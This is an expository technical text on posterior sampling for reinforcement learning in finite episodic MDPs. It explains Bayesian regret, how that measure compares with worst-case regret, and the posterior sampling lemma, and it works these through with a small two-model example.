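# Bayesian regret of posterior sampling in finite Markov decision processes

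## Finite episodic decision processes, priors over models, and the posterior sampling algorithm

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is a method for making repeated decisions in an initially unknown environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions lead to high rewards by acting and observing the results. A PSRL agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule as it gathers evidence. Before each round of decisions, the agent samples one environment from the updated distribution and acts for that round as if the sampled environment were the true one.

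PSRL extends Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule for a simpler problem now called the bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, each of which succeeds with its own fixed but unknown probability, and no choice affects later turns. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The agent's evidence amounts to 600 successes and 400 failures for action 1, 400 and 600 for action 2, and only 2 and 3 for action 3. An agent that always takes the action with the best average will choose action 1 more or less forever, although five observations are far too few to rule out action 3. Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible success rate for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. It chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities,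 given the evidence so far, that each action is the best.

Most decisions do have after-effects, and then the agent needs a plan as well as a choice.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the current state and action alone determine the distribution of the reward and the next state. We consider finite MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the agent acts over episodes of $H$ steps. Each episode begins in a state $s_1$ drawn afresh from a distribution $\rho$. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\bar r_M(s_h,a_h)$. The process then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_M(s' \mid s_h,a_h)$. Over $K$ episodes the agent takes $T = KH$ steps. The agent knows the states, the actions and $H$, but not the mean rewards or the transition probabilities.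 A model $M$ is a complete specification of these unknown quantities.

In this version, the rewards and transitions do not depend on the step $h$. Some authors allow them to, and Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show how to convert that version to this one by treating each state at each step as a separate state. This increases the number of states from $S$ to $HS$ and typically multiplies bounds on regret (the reward an agent loses by not knowing the model) by $\sqrt H$, so bounds for the two versions are not directly comparable.

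A policy $\pi$ is a complete plan, which assigns an action $\pi(s,h)$ to every state and step. The step has to come in because an agent with many steps left may do well to travel towards a distant reward, while at the last step only the immediate reward counts. The value of a policy in a model is the total reward it earns over one episode, on average:

$$V(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar r_M(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

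Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and $H$. The optimal value $V^*(M) = \max_\pi V(\pi,M)$ is the largest value any policy achieves in $M$.

Comparing all policies one by one is hopeless. There are $A^{SH}$ of them, which for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps is a number with 140 digits. The Bellman recursion, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the comparison by working backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step no reward remains, so the value of being anywhere is zero: $V^*_{H+1}(s) = 0$. At the last step the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. One step earlier, the best action maximises the immediate reward plus the average value of where it leads, and the agent has already computed those values. In general, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$,

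$$V^*_h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ \bar r_M(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_M(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{h+1}(s') \Big\}.$$

The maximising actions form an optimal policy, and the average of $V^*_1(s)$ over starting states is $V^*(M)$. The recursion takes about 10,000 multiplications for the problem whose number of policies has 140 digits. The same recursion gives the value of any fixed policy $\pi$ if it uses the action $\pi(s,h)$ instead of maximising over actions. The regret proofs rely heavily on this fact.

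### An example with two models

A very small problem is enough to work through most of the theory by hand. Each episode has two steps. At step 1, the agent chooses left or right in the start state and receives no reward. Each action leads randomly to state G or state B. At step 2, the agent receives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, whichever action it takes. The agent knows that right leads to G with probability 0.5, but it is unsure whether left does so with probability 0.9 (model 1) or 0.2 (model 2).

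The recursion takes two lines. At step 2, G is worth 1 and B is worth 0, in both models. At step 1, each action is therefore worth its probability of reaching G:

| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So left is optimal in model 1, with $V^* = 0.9$, and right is optimal in model 2, with $V^* = 0.5$.

### Prior, posterior and averages given the history

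A prior is a probability distribution over models that describes the agent's uncertainty before it sees any data. The true model, $M^*$, is random. It is drawn once from the prior and stays the same through all $K$ episodes. In the example, the prior gives each model probability 1/2.

Write $F_k$ for the history before episode $k$, meaning everything the agent has observed and every random draw it has made by then. The posterior is the distribution of $M^*$ given $F_k$. Bayes' rule carries it from one episode to the next. If $L_k(m)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the rewards and transitions of episode $k$, for the actions the agent took, then

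$$\Pr(M^* = m \mid F_{k+1}) = \frac{\Pr(M^* = m \mid F_k)\, L_k(m)}{\sum_{m'} \Pr(M^* = m' \mid F_k)\, L_k(m')}.$$

The probabilities of the agent's actions cancel out. The agent chose each action using only the history and its own random draws, so given the history, that action was equally likely under every model.

Suppose the agent goes left in the first episode and lands in G. Model 1 gave this outcome probability 0.9 and model 2 gave it 0.2, so the posterior probability of model 1 is $0.45/(0.45+0.10) = 9/11$, about 0.82. If left had led to B, the posterior probability would be $0.05/(0.05+0.40) = 1/9$. Going right leaves the posterior unchanged because both models give every outcome of right the same probability. Over repeated updates, each G after left multiplies the odds on model 1 by 4.5 and each B after left divides them by 8, so the order does not matter.

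Usually the agent is unsure of every transition probability and has a continuum of models to consider. The standard prior is then a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. This is a distribution over probability vectors, and its parameters $\alpha(s')$ act as imaginary counts of past moves to each next state $s'$. After each transition, the agent adds one to the count of the next state it observed. The mean estimate of $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is $\alpha(s')$ divided by the sum of the counts for that pair. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre proved that if the transition probabilities for different pairs are independent under the prior, they are also independent under every posterior, so an agent can sample a whole model by sampling each row of the transition table separately.

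Two facts about averages complete the toolkit. The conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[X \mid F_k]$ is the average of a quantity $X$ over whatever remains uncertain once the history is fixed. It depends on the history, so before the history has happened it is itself random. The tower property is the rule that averaging it over all possible histories gives back the plain average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid F_k]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[X].$$

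In the example, let $X = V^*(M^*)$ be the unknown optimal value. Its prior mean is $\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.7$. Suppose the agent goes left once. After G, which has prior probability 0.55, the mean of $X$ rises to about 0.827. After B, which has probability 0.45, it falls to about 0.544. Weighting these means by their probabilities gives $0.455 + 0.245 = 0.7$ again, so although data can raise or lower the agent's estimate, the expected change under its own prior is zero.

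### The algorithm

PSRL takes a prior as its input and repeats four steps for each episode $k = 1, \dots, K$:

1. Draw one model $M_k$ from the posterior given $F_k$.
2. Compute a policy $\pi_k$ that is optimal in $M_k$, by the backward recursion.
3. Follow $\pi_k$ for all $H$ steps of the episode, in the true process $M^*$, and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Update the posterior.

In the example, the first draw gives model 1 or model 2 with equal probability, and the agent goes left if it draws model 1 and right if it draws model 2. After left and G, it goes left again with probability 9/11, and after left and B, with probability 1/9.

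Because of that last 1/9, PSRL can recover from an unlucky first episode that would make a greedy agent abandon left for good. The greedy agent always takes the action with the higher average value under its posterior. If $p$ is the probability of model 1, left has average value $0.2 + 0.7p$, so the greedy agent goes left only when $p$ exceeds 3/7. It starts with left, but if the first try ends in B, $p$ drops to 1/9 and it switches to right. Since right carries no information about left, it never switches back. When model 1 is true, this happens in the first episode with probability 1/10, and from then on the agent earns 0.5 per episode when it could earn 0.9. After the same bad luck, a PSRL agent still tries left about one episode in nine, and if left is good, the results will raise the probability of model 1 again.

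PSRL is also not the best possible response to the agent's uncertainty. With a single episode to play, going left earns 0.55 on average and going right earns 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward goes left. PSRL chooses each with probability 1/2 and earns 0.525 on average. With many episodes ahead, the Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected total reward under the prior, would also account for the value of what it might learn from each action, so it would have to plan over all the posteriors it could reach. This can be done by hand for two models and one uncertain action, but Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, call the calculation intractable for anything beyond the simplest toy problems.

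In each episode, PSRL needs only one exact draw from the posterior and the solution of one known MDP. Under optimism, the main rival principle, the agent acts on the best model that the data still allow, so many optimistic methods must optimise over a whole family of models at once. The exact draw is the more delicate of PSRL's two requirements. It is easy with Dirichlet priors, but for priors without a closed-form posterior, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, suggest approximate samplers such as Metropolis–Hastings. The algorithm can run with these samplers, but the regret proofs use the fact that $M_k$ and $M^*$ have the same distribution given the history, which holds only approximately when the draw is approximate.

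The agent also keeps $M_k$ for the whole episode. This makes no difference in the two-step example, which has only one real decision. It does matter in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle, ten steps from either end, episodes last ten steps, and a reward is equally likely to be at either end. An agent that keeps its sampled model walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is. An agent that drew a new model at every step would reach an end only if all ten draws agreed, which happens on average once in 512 episodes, and until then it would learn nothing about where the reward is.

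### Origin and name

William R. Thompson proposed the sampling idea in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) returned to the problem of dividing trials between treatments based on their past successes and failures. The idea then received little attention. Russo and colleagues note that others independently rediscovered it several times, and that it attracted wide interest only after two influential articles showed how well it performed in experiments.

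Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended posterior sampling to MDPs under the name Bayesian dynamic programming. He built on the work of Dearden and colleagues, who drew many models from a posterior over MDPs, solved each one, and used the spread of the solutions to estimate the value of exploring an action further. Strens instead drew a single model and argued for keeping it over a series of actions, because an agent can test a hypothesis only through a coherent course of action. He used a simplified posterior that allowed, for each state-action pair, only the next states already seen plus one more. Early draws therefore came from a set of models that might not include the true one, and the set widened as the agent saw more.

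Osband and colleagues gave the method its present name in 2013, dropping the old one because the method is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation of this". In the same paper, they gave what had been mainly a heuristic a guarantee by bounding its Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over the prior.

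## What Bayesian regret measures

Regret is the reward an agent gives up because it does not know the true model. If the agent follows the policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its episode regret is

$$\Delta_k = V^*(M^*) - V(\pi_k, M^*).$$

Both terms are average rewards in the true model, one for the best policy and one for the policy the agent chose. Episode regret is therefore never negative, and it never exceeds $H$, the most an agent can earn in an episode. Because both terms are averages, luck within the episode does not affect regret. In the example with two models, an agent that goes left in model 1 and lands in B earns nothing, but its regret is zero because left was the right choice. An agent that goes left in model 2 and lands in G has a regret of 0.3, although it collects the full reward.

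Total regret is the sum $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_K$. Before the run begins this sum is random, and Osband and colleagues list what it depends on: the true model, the agent's own random draws and, through the history, the transitions and rewards of earlier episodes. Bayesian regret is the average over all of these:

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k\Big].$$

### What the average runs over

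A run starts with the draw of $M^*$ and ends with the last episode. Bayesian regret is the mean total regret over many such runs, each with its own $M^*$. Goo and Hong (2026) describe the expectation in the same way in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*.

Within one run, $M^*$ stays fixed while the agent redraws $M_k$ every episode, and PSRL needs both. If the true model changed at random before every episode, past observations would carry no information about the next model. If the agent kept its first draw $M_1$ in every episode, it would never correct a wrong guess. In the example, either change would keep the expected regret of every episode at its first-episode value.

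That first-episode regret is easy to work out. The agent draws $M_1$ from the same even prior as $M^*$ and independently of it, so the four combinations are equally likely:

| True model $M^*$ | Drawn model $M_1$ | Action | Value of the action | Optimal value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | Left | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
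| 2 | 2 | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average is $0.7/4 = 0.175$, which is also the gap between the mean optimal value of 0.7 and PSRL's average reward of 0.525.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that the prior in this average can be read in two ways. It can describe a real process that draws the model, which makes Bayesian regret a true long-run average, or it can express only the agent's beliefs, which makes Bayesian regret the regret the agent expects. The mathematics is the same either way, but the reading greatly affects how much one should care about the result.

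### The benchmark and the best possible learner

Regret compares the agent with one that knows $M^*$ from the start. In general no learner can match this benchmark, because the agent has no data before the first episode and must choose in the same way whichever model is true. In the example, left is wrong in model 2 and right is wrong in model 1.

So part of the regret is unavoidable. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call this part the minimum Bayesian regret: the gap between the reward of an agent that knows the environment and that of the best agent that has to learn about it. The agent that attains the minimum is the Bayes-optimal one: because the benchmark's reward does not depend on what the learner does, maximising expected reward and minimising Bayesian regret come to the same thing. (The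 terms can mislead here. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the Bayes-optimal agent with a "regret-minimizing" one, but there the phrase refers to the maximum regret over models, not the average.)

Kleine Buening and colleagues split any agent's Bayesian regret into the minimum Bayesian regret and the agent's loss relative to the Bayes-optimal learner. A large Bayesian regret can therefore come from a poor algorithm or just a hard problem.

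In the first episode of the example, going left has an expected regret of $\tfrac12(0.3) = 0.15$, and going right has $\tfrac12(0.4) = 0.2$. PSRL's expected regret is 0.175, so over a single episode it gives up 0.025 of expected reward compared with going left, which achieves the minimum regret.

More episodes change the picture. If an episode begins with posterior probability $p$ on model 1, PSRL goes right in model 1 with probability $p(1-p)$ and left in model 2 with the same probability, so its expected regret for that episode is $0.4\,p(1-p) + 0.3\,p(1-p) = 0.7\,p(1-p)$. The three values that $p$ can have after one episode, 1/2, 9/11 and 1/9, give regrets of 0.175, 0.104 and 0.069. Weighting them by their probabilities of 0.5, 0.275 and 0.225 gives about 0.132 for the second episode. The same calculation gives 0.100 for the third. The totals are:

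| Agent | 1 episode | 2 episodes | 3 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Always right | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| PSRL | 0.175 | 0.307 | 0.407 |
| Bayes-optimal for that number of episodes | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.244 |

Always going left has slightly lower total regret than PSRL after two episodes and higher total regret after three. The gap then keeps widening, because always going left adds 0.15 to its regret every episode, while PSRL's regret per episode keeps falling. In model 2, each try of left typically divides the odds on model 1 by about four, so PSRL waits about four times as long before the next try. It goes left only a few times in a thousand episodes, and its total regret grows roughly like the logarithm of $K$.

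This is why regret theory studies how regret grows with $K$. An agent that repeats the same mistake in every episode has regret proportional to $K$, however small the loss per episode. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average regret per episode tends to zero. If total regret grows like $\sqrt K$, for instance, a hundred times as many episodes bring only ten times the regret. Goo and Hong explain that no agent can achieve slower growth than $\sqrt K$ for the hardest priors, but that not every prior is hard, and the one in the example is easy.

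Short runs can also make a bad rule look good. For up to three episodes, the Bayes-optimal agent in the table acts the same as the greedy agent. But the greedy agent permanently stops choosing left after a B in the first or second episode. The prior probability that model 1 is true and this happens is 0.095, and the regret is then 0.4 per episode. The greedy agent's regret therefore also grows in proportion to $K$, at a rate of at least 0.038 per episode. A Bayes-optimal agent with twenty episodes left would try left again.

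Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the Bayesian regret of PSRL and of the Bayes-optimal learner exactly in a small task with two candidate MDPs, for every prior on the two. The Bayes-optimal regret is piecewise linear in the prior, and PSRL's is a smooth quadratic curve. The first episode of the example shows the same pattern. The minimum regret is the smaller of $0.4p$ and $0.3(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 3/7$. PSRL's regret, $0.7\,p(1-p)$, equals the minimum at that peak because the agent is indifferent between left and right there, so randomising does not increase regret. At any other $p$ between 0 and 1, PSRL's regret is higher because it sometimes chooses an action that its posterior rates as worse.

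For bandits, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that Thompson sampling picks something other than the best action at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. The result holds for any number of rounds but requires the actions to be independent under the prior, so that trying one gives no information about the others. The two-model example meets this condition because only its first step involves a real choice, but most MDPs do not. The factor of two does not carry over to regret. In the two-model example with $p = 0.95$, PSRL's expected regret for a single episode is about 0.033, while the minimum is 0.015. The gap is this large because most of PSRL's extra mistakes are the kind that loses more reward.

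The gap can matter in practice when runs are short. In the experiments of *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020), policies tuned to the problem by a search procedure corrected weaknesses of Thompson sampling when the horizon was short or the rewards of some actions were much noisier than those of others. They also improved on it substantially in a standard problem with a long horizon, where Thompson sampling is expected to do well.

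### Averages and worst cases

Let $R_K(m)$ be the expected total regret when the true model is $m$, averaged over the agent's draws and the outcomes. Bayesian regret is the average of $R_K(m)$ over the prior. Most of the literature on regret does not average over models. Worst-case regret is the maximum of $R_K(m)$ over a class of models, and minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any agent can achieve.

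The two criteria can rank the same agents differently, even over one episode:

| Agent | Regret in model 1 | Regret in model 2 | Average, equal prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Always right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PSRL, equal prior | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Left with probability 4/7 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

Going left has the lowest average regret, but PSRL has a lower worst-case regret than either fixed choice. The agent in the last row has the same regret in both models, and no agent has a lower worst-case regret.

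A worst-case bound on expected regret also bounds Bayesian regret for every prior on the class, because an average never exceeds a maximum. Worst-case theorems often hold only with probability $1-\delta$. Total regret is at most $T$, so the remaining cases add at most $\delta T$ to the average, which is only 1 if $\delta = 1/T$. Osband and Van Roy call Bayesian bounds weaker in general, and note that a Bayesian bound does not generally imply a worst-case bound.

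Suppose the prior gives model 1 a probability of only 1/1000, but model 1 is true. PSRL goes right until it samples model 1, losing 0.4 per episode. Going right gives it no information about which model is true, so it takes about 1000 episodes to sample model 1, and its regret is about 400 before it first tries left. Bayesian regret weights that loss by the prior probability of 1/1000, so it contributes only about 0.4 to the average. A bound of B on Bayesian regret therefore guarantees only that the regret in a given model is at most B divided by that model's prior probability.

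A Bayesian regret bound that holds for every prior, such as the one Goo and Hong prove for PSRL, does not by itself bound PSRL's worst-case regret. It would for a fixed agent, since Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the worst prior for a fixed agent gives exactly its worst-case regret. But PSRL takes the prior as an input, so the bound covers a different agent for each prior, and each of those agents has the correct prior. For example, PSRL with a prior that is certain of model 1 goes left at once and has no regret, but this does not bound the regret of PSRL with another prior when model 1 is true.

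The best achievable regret is still the same under both criteria if an adversary picks the prior and the agent knows it. In the example, the adversary's best choice is to give model 1 probability 3/7, which forces a regret of 0.171 in one episode, exactly the minimax regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved this equality for finite sets of MDPs with known rewards. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extended it to infinite sets of models, provided that the set is compact and regret is bounded and varies continuously with the model. The equality does not make PSRL a minimax agent. Under the adversary's prior, PSRL goes left with probability 3/7 instead of 4/7, and its regret in model 1 is 0.229.

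Bayesian regret is favored mostly by researchers who want to make use of prior knowledge. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) observe that earlier regret bounds for posterior sampling each fixed one convenient, uninformative prior, mostly in problems where actions are unrelated. They consider the ability to include prior knowledge one of the method's greatest strengths, so they wanted results for arbitrary priors and for problems where one action carries information about others. Averaging regret over the prior gives meaningful bounds at that level of generality, and they also find the analysis more elegant. According to the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a Bayesian proof based on information gain extends to much richer decision problems, while its worst-case counterpart works only for simple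 bandits.

Russo and Van Roy also describe a case in which average and worst-case regret are equal. The reward is linear in the action's features and the unknown coefficients are uniformly distributed on a sphere, so by symmetry posterior sampling has the same regret whatever the true coefficients are. The two measures differ substantially only when some models are much harder for the agent than others.

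Researchers in the worst-case tradition question where the prior comes from. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose one from first principles without domain knowledge. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that Bayesian bounds generally assume the algorithm knows the prior. Belomestny and colleagues add that an algorithm with low average regret can still learn slowly on some hard MDPs. These objections are strongest when the prior is chosen for mathematical convenience, as Dirichlet priors often are, and much weaker when it summarises real frequencies, such as those from many earlier machines of the same type.

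Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, call worst-case regret strictly stronger than Bayesian regret when the reward distributions are known and only the transitions are uncertain. When the reward distributions are unknown, worst-case bounds like theirs require bounded rewards, while Bayesian bounds can allow priors under which rewards are unbounded. In that case, neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

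## Why the true and the sampled model have the same conditional distribution

Episode regret depends on the optimal value $V^*(M^*)$, which the agent never observes. Regret proofs for PSRL instead use the optimal value of the sampled model $M_k$, which the agent can compute in every episode. Given the history $F_k$, $M^*$ and $M_k$ have the same distribution. This fact is called posterior matching or the posterior sampling lemma, and is unrelated to the communication scheme also called posterior matching. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) traces the key observation to Russo and Van Roy, who worked on problems with one decision per round. Osband and colleagues stated it for MDPs.

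### The identity and its proof

Let $g$ be a bounded function that assigns a number to each model, and suppose the history fixes which function $g$ is. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*) \mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k) \mid F_k].$$

Write $\mu_k$ for the posterior, so that $\mu_k(m) = \Pr(M^* = m \mid F_k)$. By definition, $M^*$ has the distribution $\mu_k$ given the history. The agent draws $M_k$ from $\mu_k$ with fresh random numbers, so $M_k$ also has the distribution $\mu_k$ given the history. The average of $g$ depends only on the distribution of the model we put into it, and therefore

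$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*) \mid F_k] = \sum_m g(m)\,\mu_k(m) = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k) \mid F_k].$$

For a continuum of models, an integral replaces the sum. In the two-model example, after left and G, the true model and the model the agent is about to draw both have a mean optimal value of about 0.827.

The proof is so short that it looks like a tautology, and it requires almost no assumptions about the prior. Goo and Hong point out that a posterior exists for any prior over finite MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, including priors that have no density or that make all the unknown quantities depend on one another. The identity can fail only on histories that have probability zero under the prior, and these do not affect any average.

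Averaging both sides over histories gives $\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)] = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k)]$ by the tower property. This is much weaker than the conditional identity, because an agent that ignored its data and drew from the prior in every episode would also satisfy it for any $g$ chosen in advance. For example, the mean optimal value would be 0.7 for both the true model and the agent's drawn models in every episode. But after left and G, the true model's conditional mean is 0.827 while this agent's is still 0.7, so the conditional identity fails.

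### Choosing the function after seeing the data

Before the run begins, $g$ may be random. "Fixed by the history" means that anyone who knows $F_k$ knows exactly which function $g$ is. An analyst may therefore choose $g$ after looking at the data.

Regret proofs use this freedom for confidence sets. Let $C_k$ be a set of models that the analyst computes from the history, and let $g(m)$ be 1 if $m$ lies outside $C_k$ and 0 otherwise. Posterior matching then gives

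$$\Pr(M_k \notin C_k \mid F_k) = \Pr(M^* \notin C_k \mid F_k).$$

Suppose that in the example $C_2$ contains every model with posterior probability of at least 0.2. After left and G, it contains only model 1, and the true and drawn models each lie outside it with probability 2/11. After left and B, it contains only model 2, and the probability is 1/9 for both. The set changes with the data, but the two probabilities are always equal. So a proof that $C_k$ contains the true model with high probability also applies to the drawn model.

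Russo and Van Roy apply the same reasoning to upper confidence bounds, which are high estimates of each action's value. Given the history, the bound at the action the agent chooses has the same mean as the bound at the best action. This holds for any bound computed from the history, and the agent does not need to compute one.

The function cannot depend on $M_k$ or on anything that happens during episode $k$. To see why $M_k$ is excluded, let $g(m)$ be 1 if $m = M_k$ and 0 otherwise. Then $g(M_k)$ is always 1, but in the first episode of the example $g(M^*)$ is 1 only half the time.

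### What the proof assumes

The true and sampled models have the same conditional distribution only if the agent computes its posterior from the prior that generates $M^*$. Suppose there are two possible models and the agent's prior gives each probability 0.5, but $M^*$ is model 1 with probability 0.9. Before the first episode, the mean optimal value could then be 0.7 for the sampled model and 0.86 for the true model. Guarantees under a wrong prior need other arguments.

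Updating and sampling must also be exact. If the agent's sampler draws model 1 with probability 0.75 after left and G, when the posterior probability is 9/11, the mean optimal value of the drawn model is 0.8 instead of 0.827. If the sampler's probability for every set of models is within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior probability, the mean of $g$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of $g$. Values lie between 0 and $H$, so their mean is off by at most $\varepsilon H$.

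The agent needs new randomness for each draw. In the example, it can draw a model by generating a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and picking model 1 if $U$ is smaller than the posterior probability of model 1. Suppose it generates $U$ once and uses it in every episode. If it goes left in the first episode, $U$ must be below 1/2. After landing in B, it would then pick model 1 again with probability $(1/9)/(1/2) = 2/9$, twice the posterior probability, and after landing in G it would pick model 1 every time. Each draw looks correct on its own, but the earlier actions reveal information about $U$.

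Finally, the agent must be able to tell from the history when it is time to draw. With episodes of $H$ steps this is automatic, since the times are known in advance. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, proved the identity for random times too, as long as the data up to that moment settle whether the moment has come. Such a time is called a stopping time. *Online Learning for Stochastic Shortest Path Model via Posterior Sampling* (2021) and *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) rely on the same version. (Episodes whose length depends on the data cause trouble in a later step of the regret proof.)

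The true and sampled models can have different distributions if we select episodes based on their outcomes. For example, among runs in which the agent goes left in the first episode and lands in B, the sampled model is always model 1, because otherwise the agent would have gone right. The true model is model 1 in only one ninth of these runs.

### Why the agent's choice of data does not bias the posterior

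A PSRL agent decides which data to collect based on the data it already has, and this is a familiar source of bias. Suppose model 1 is true and an agent tries left once, then a second time only if the first try led to G. The first try leads to B with probability 0.1, the two tries lead to G and then B with probability 0.09, and both lead to G with probability 0.81. The fraction of tries that lead to G is therefore $0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.81 = 0.855$ on average, although the true probability is 0.9. The average is too low because the agent stops after a first B, leaving the fraction at 0, but tries again after a first G, which can lower the fraction from 1 to 0.5.

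The posterior does not have this problem. In 1,000 runs, with model 1 true in 500 and model 2 in the other 500, about 50 of the model 1 runs and 400 of the model 2 runs stop after an immediate B. Model 1 is true in one ninth of these 450 runs, which is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives. The stopping rule treats a given history the same way under both models, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, as the probabilities of the agent's actions do.

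Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, proved a related fact about Thompson sampling with one true model held fixed. The reciprocal of that model's posterior probability stays the same on average from one round to the next. In the example, let model 1 be true with posterior probability 1/2, so the reciprocal is 2. Going left changes it to 11/9 with probability 0.9 and to 9 with probability 0.1, and the average is $1.1 + 0.9 = 2$. Going right leaves it at 2. The agent therefore cannot change the average by how it chooses between left and right.

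This argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions using only the history and its own random numbers. Suppose instead that a supervisor who knows the true model sends the agent left only when model 1 is true. The instruction to go left then shows that model 1 is true, but the update formula does not account for this. After left and G, it gives model 1 a probability of 9/11 instead of 1. The posterior can also be wrong if data are lost selectively. For example, an agent that records each G but forgets each B will become sure of model 1 whichever model is true.

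### What does not follow

$M_k$ and $M^*$ can be different models even though they have the same conditional distribution. Given the history, they are independent, because the only remaining randomness in $M_k$ comes from a random number that is independent of the true model. With posterior probability $p$ on model 1, they coincide with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This probability is 1/2 in the first episode and about 0.70 after left and G.

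The true and sampled models are independent given the history, but not unconditionally. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the first episode, PSRL draws the true model for the second episode with probability 0.62, compared with 0.5 if the draw were independent of the true model.

The sampled model has the same conditional distribution as the true one only if the agent draws it from the joint posterior, because the components of a model may be dependent. Suppose the agent knows that one of left and right leads to G with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, and considers both assignments equally likely. The optimal value is then certain to be 0.9. If the agent drew the two probabilities separately, each with the correct odds, a quarter of its models would have 0.2 for both actions, and the mean optimal value would be 0.725. Independent draws for each state-action pair are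 valid only when the posterior is independent across pairs, as it is with the separate Dirichlet priors.

The policy $\pi_k$ is related differently to $M_k$ than to $M^*$, because the agent chose it to suit $M_k$. The table gives the probability of each combination of model and action in the first episode of the example. The last column gives the average value of the action in the model it is paired with.

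| Pair | Model 1, left | Model 1, right | Model 2, left | Model 2, right | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn model and its optimal policy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.7 |
| True model and its optimal policy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.7 |
| True model and PSRL's policy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.525 |

The first two rows agree, as matching requires. In the third row, the policy suits the model only by chance. So the policy's value under the sampled model, $V(\pi_1, M_1)$, averages 0.7, but its value under the true model, $V(\pi_1, M^*)$, averages 0.525. The gap of 0.175 equals PSRL's expected regret in that episode. This equality holds in general, and the regret proofs build on it.

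Matching does not apply to the function $g(m) = V(\pi_k, m)$, because $\pi_k$ depends on the new draw and so the history does not fix $g$. If the history does fix a policy, that policy has the same mean value in the true model and the drawn one. For example, always going left has a mean value of 0.55 in both.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) makes the same distinction for actions. Given the history, the action that Thompson sampling chooses is independent of the best action and of the outcomes. In the example, learning that left is the best action should raise its expected value from 0.55 to 0.9, but learning only that the agent went left should leave it at 0.55, because the agent's choice is no evidence that left is good.

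### Probability matching for policies

Let $\pi^*(m)$ be the optimal policy of model $m$, with a fixed rule for choosing among policies that tie. PSRL follows $\pi_k = \pi^*(M_k)$, and the true optimal policy is $\pi^*(M^*)$. For any policy $\pi$, take $g(m)$ to be 1 if $\pi^*(m) = \pi$ and 0 otherwise. Posterior matching then gives

$$\Pr(\pi_k = \pi \mid F_k) = \Pr(\pi^*(M^*) = \pi \mid F_k).$$

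PSRL thus follows each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal, a property called probability matching. Other ways of drawing a policy with these probabilities, with or without a model, have the same Bayesian regret, because the draw affects the interaction with the environment only through the policy.

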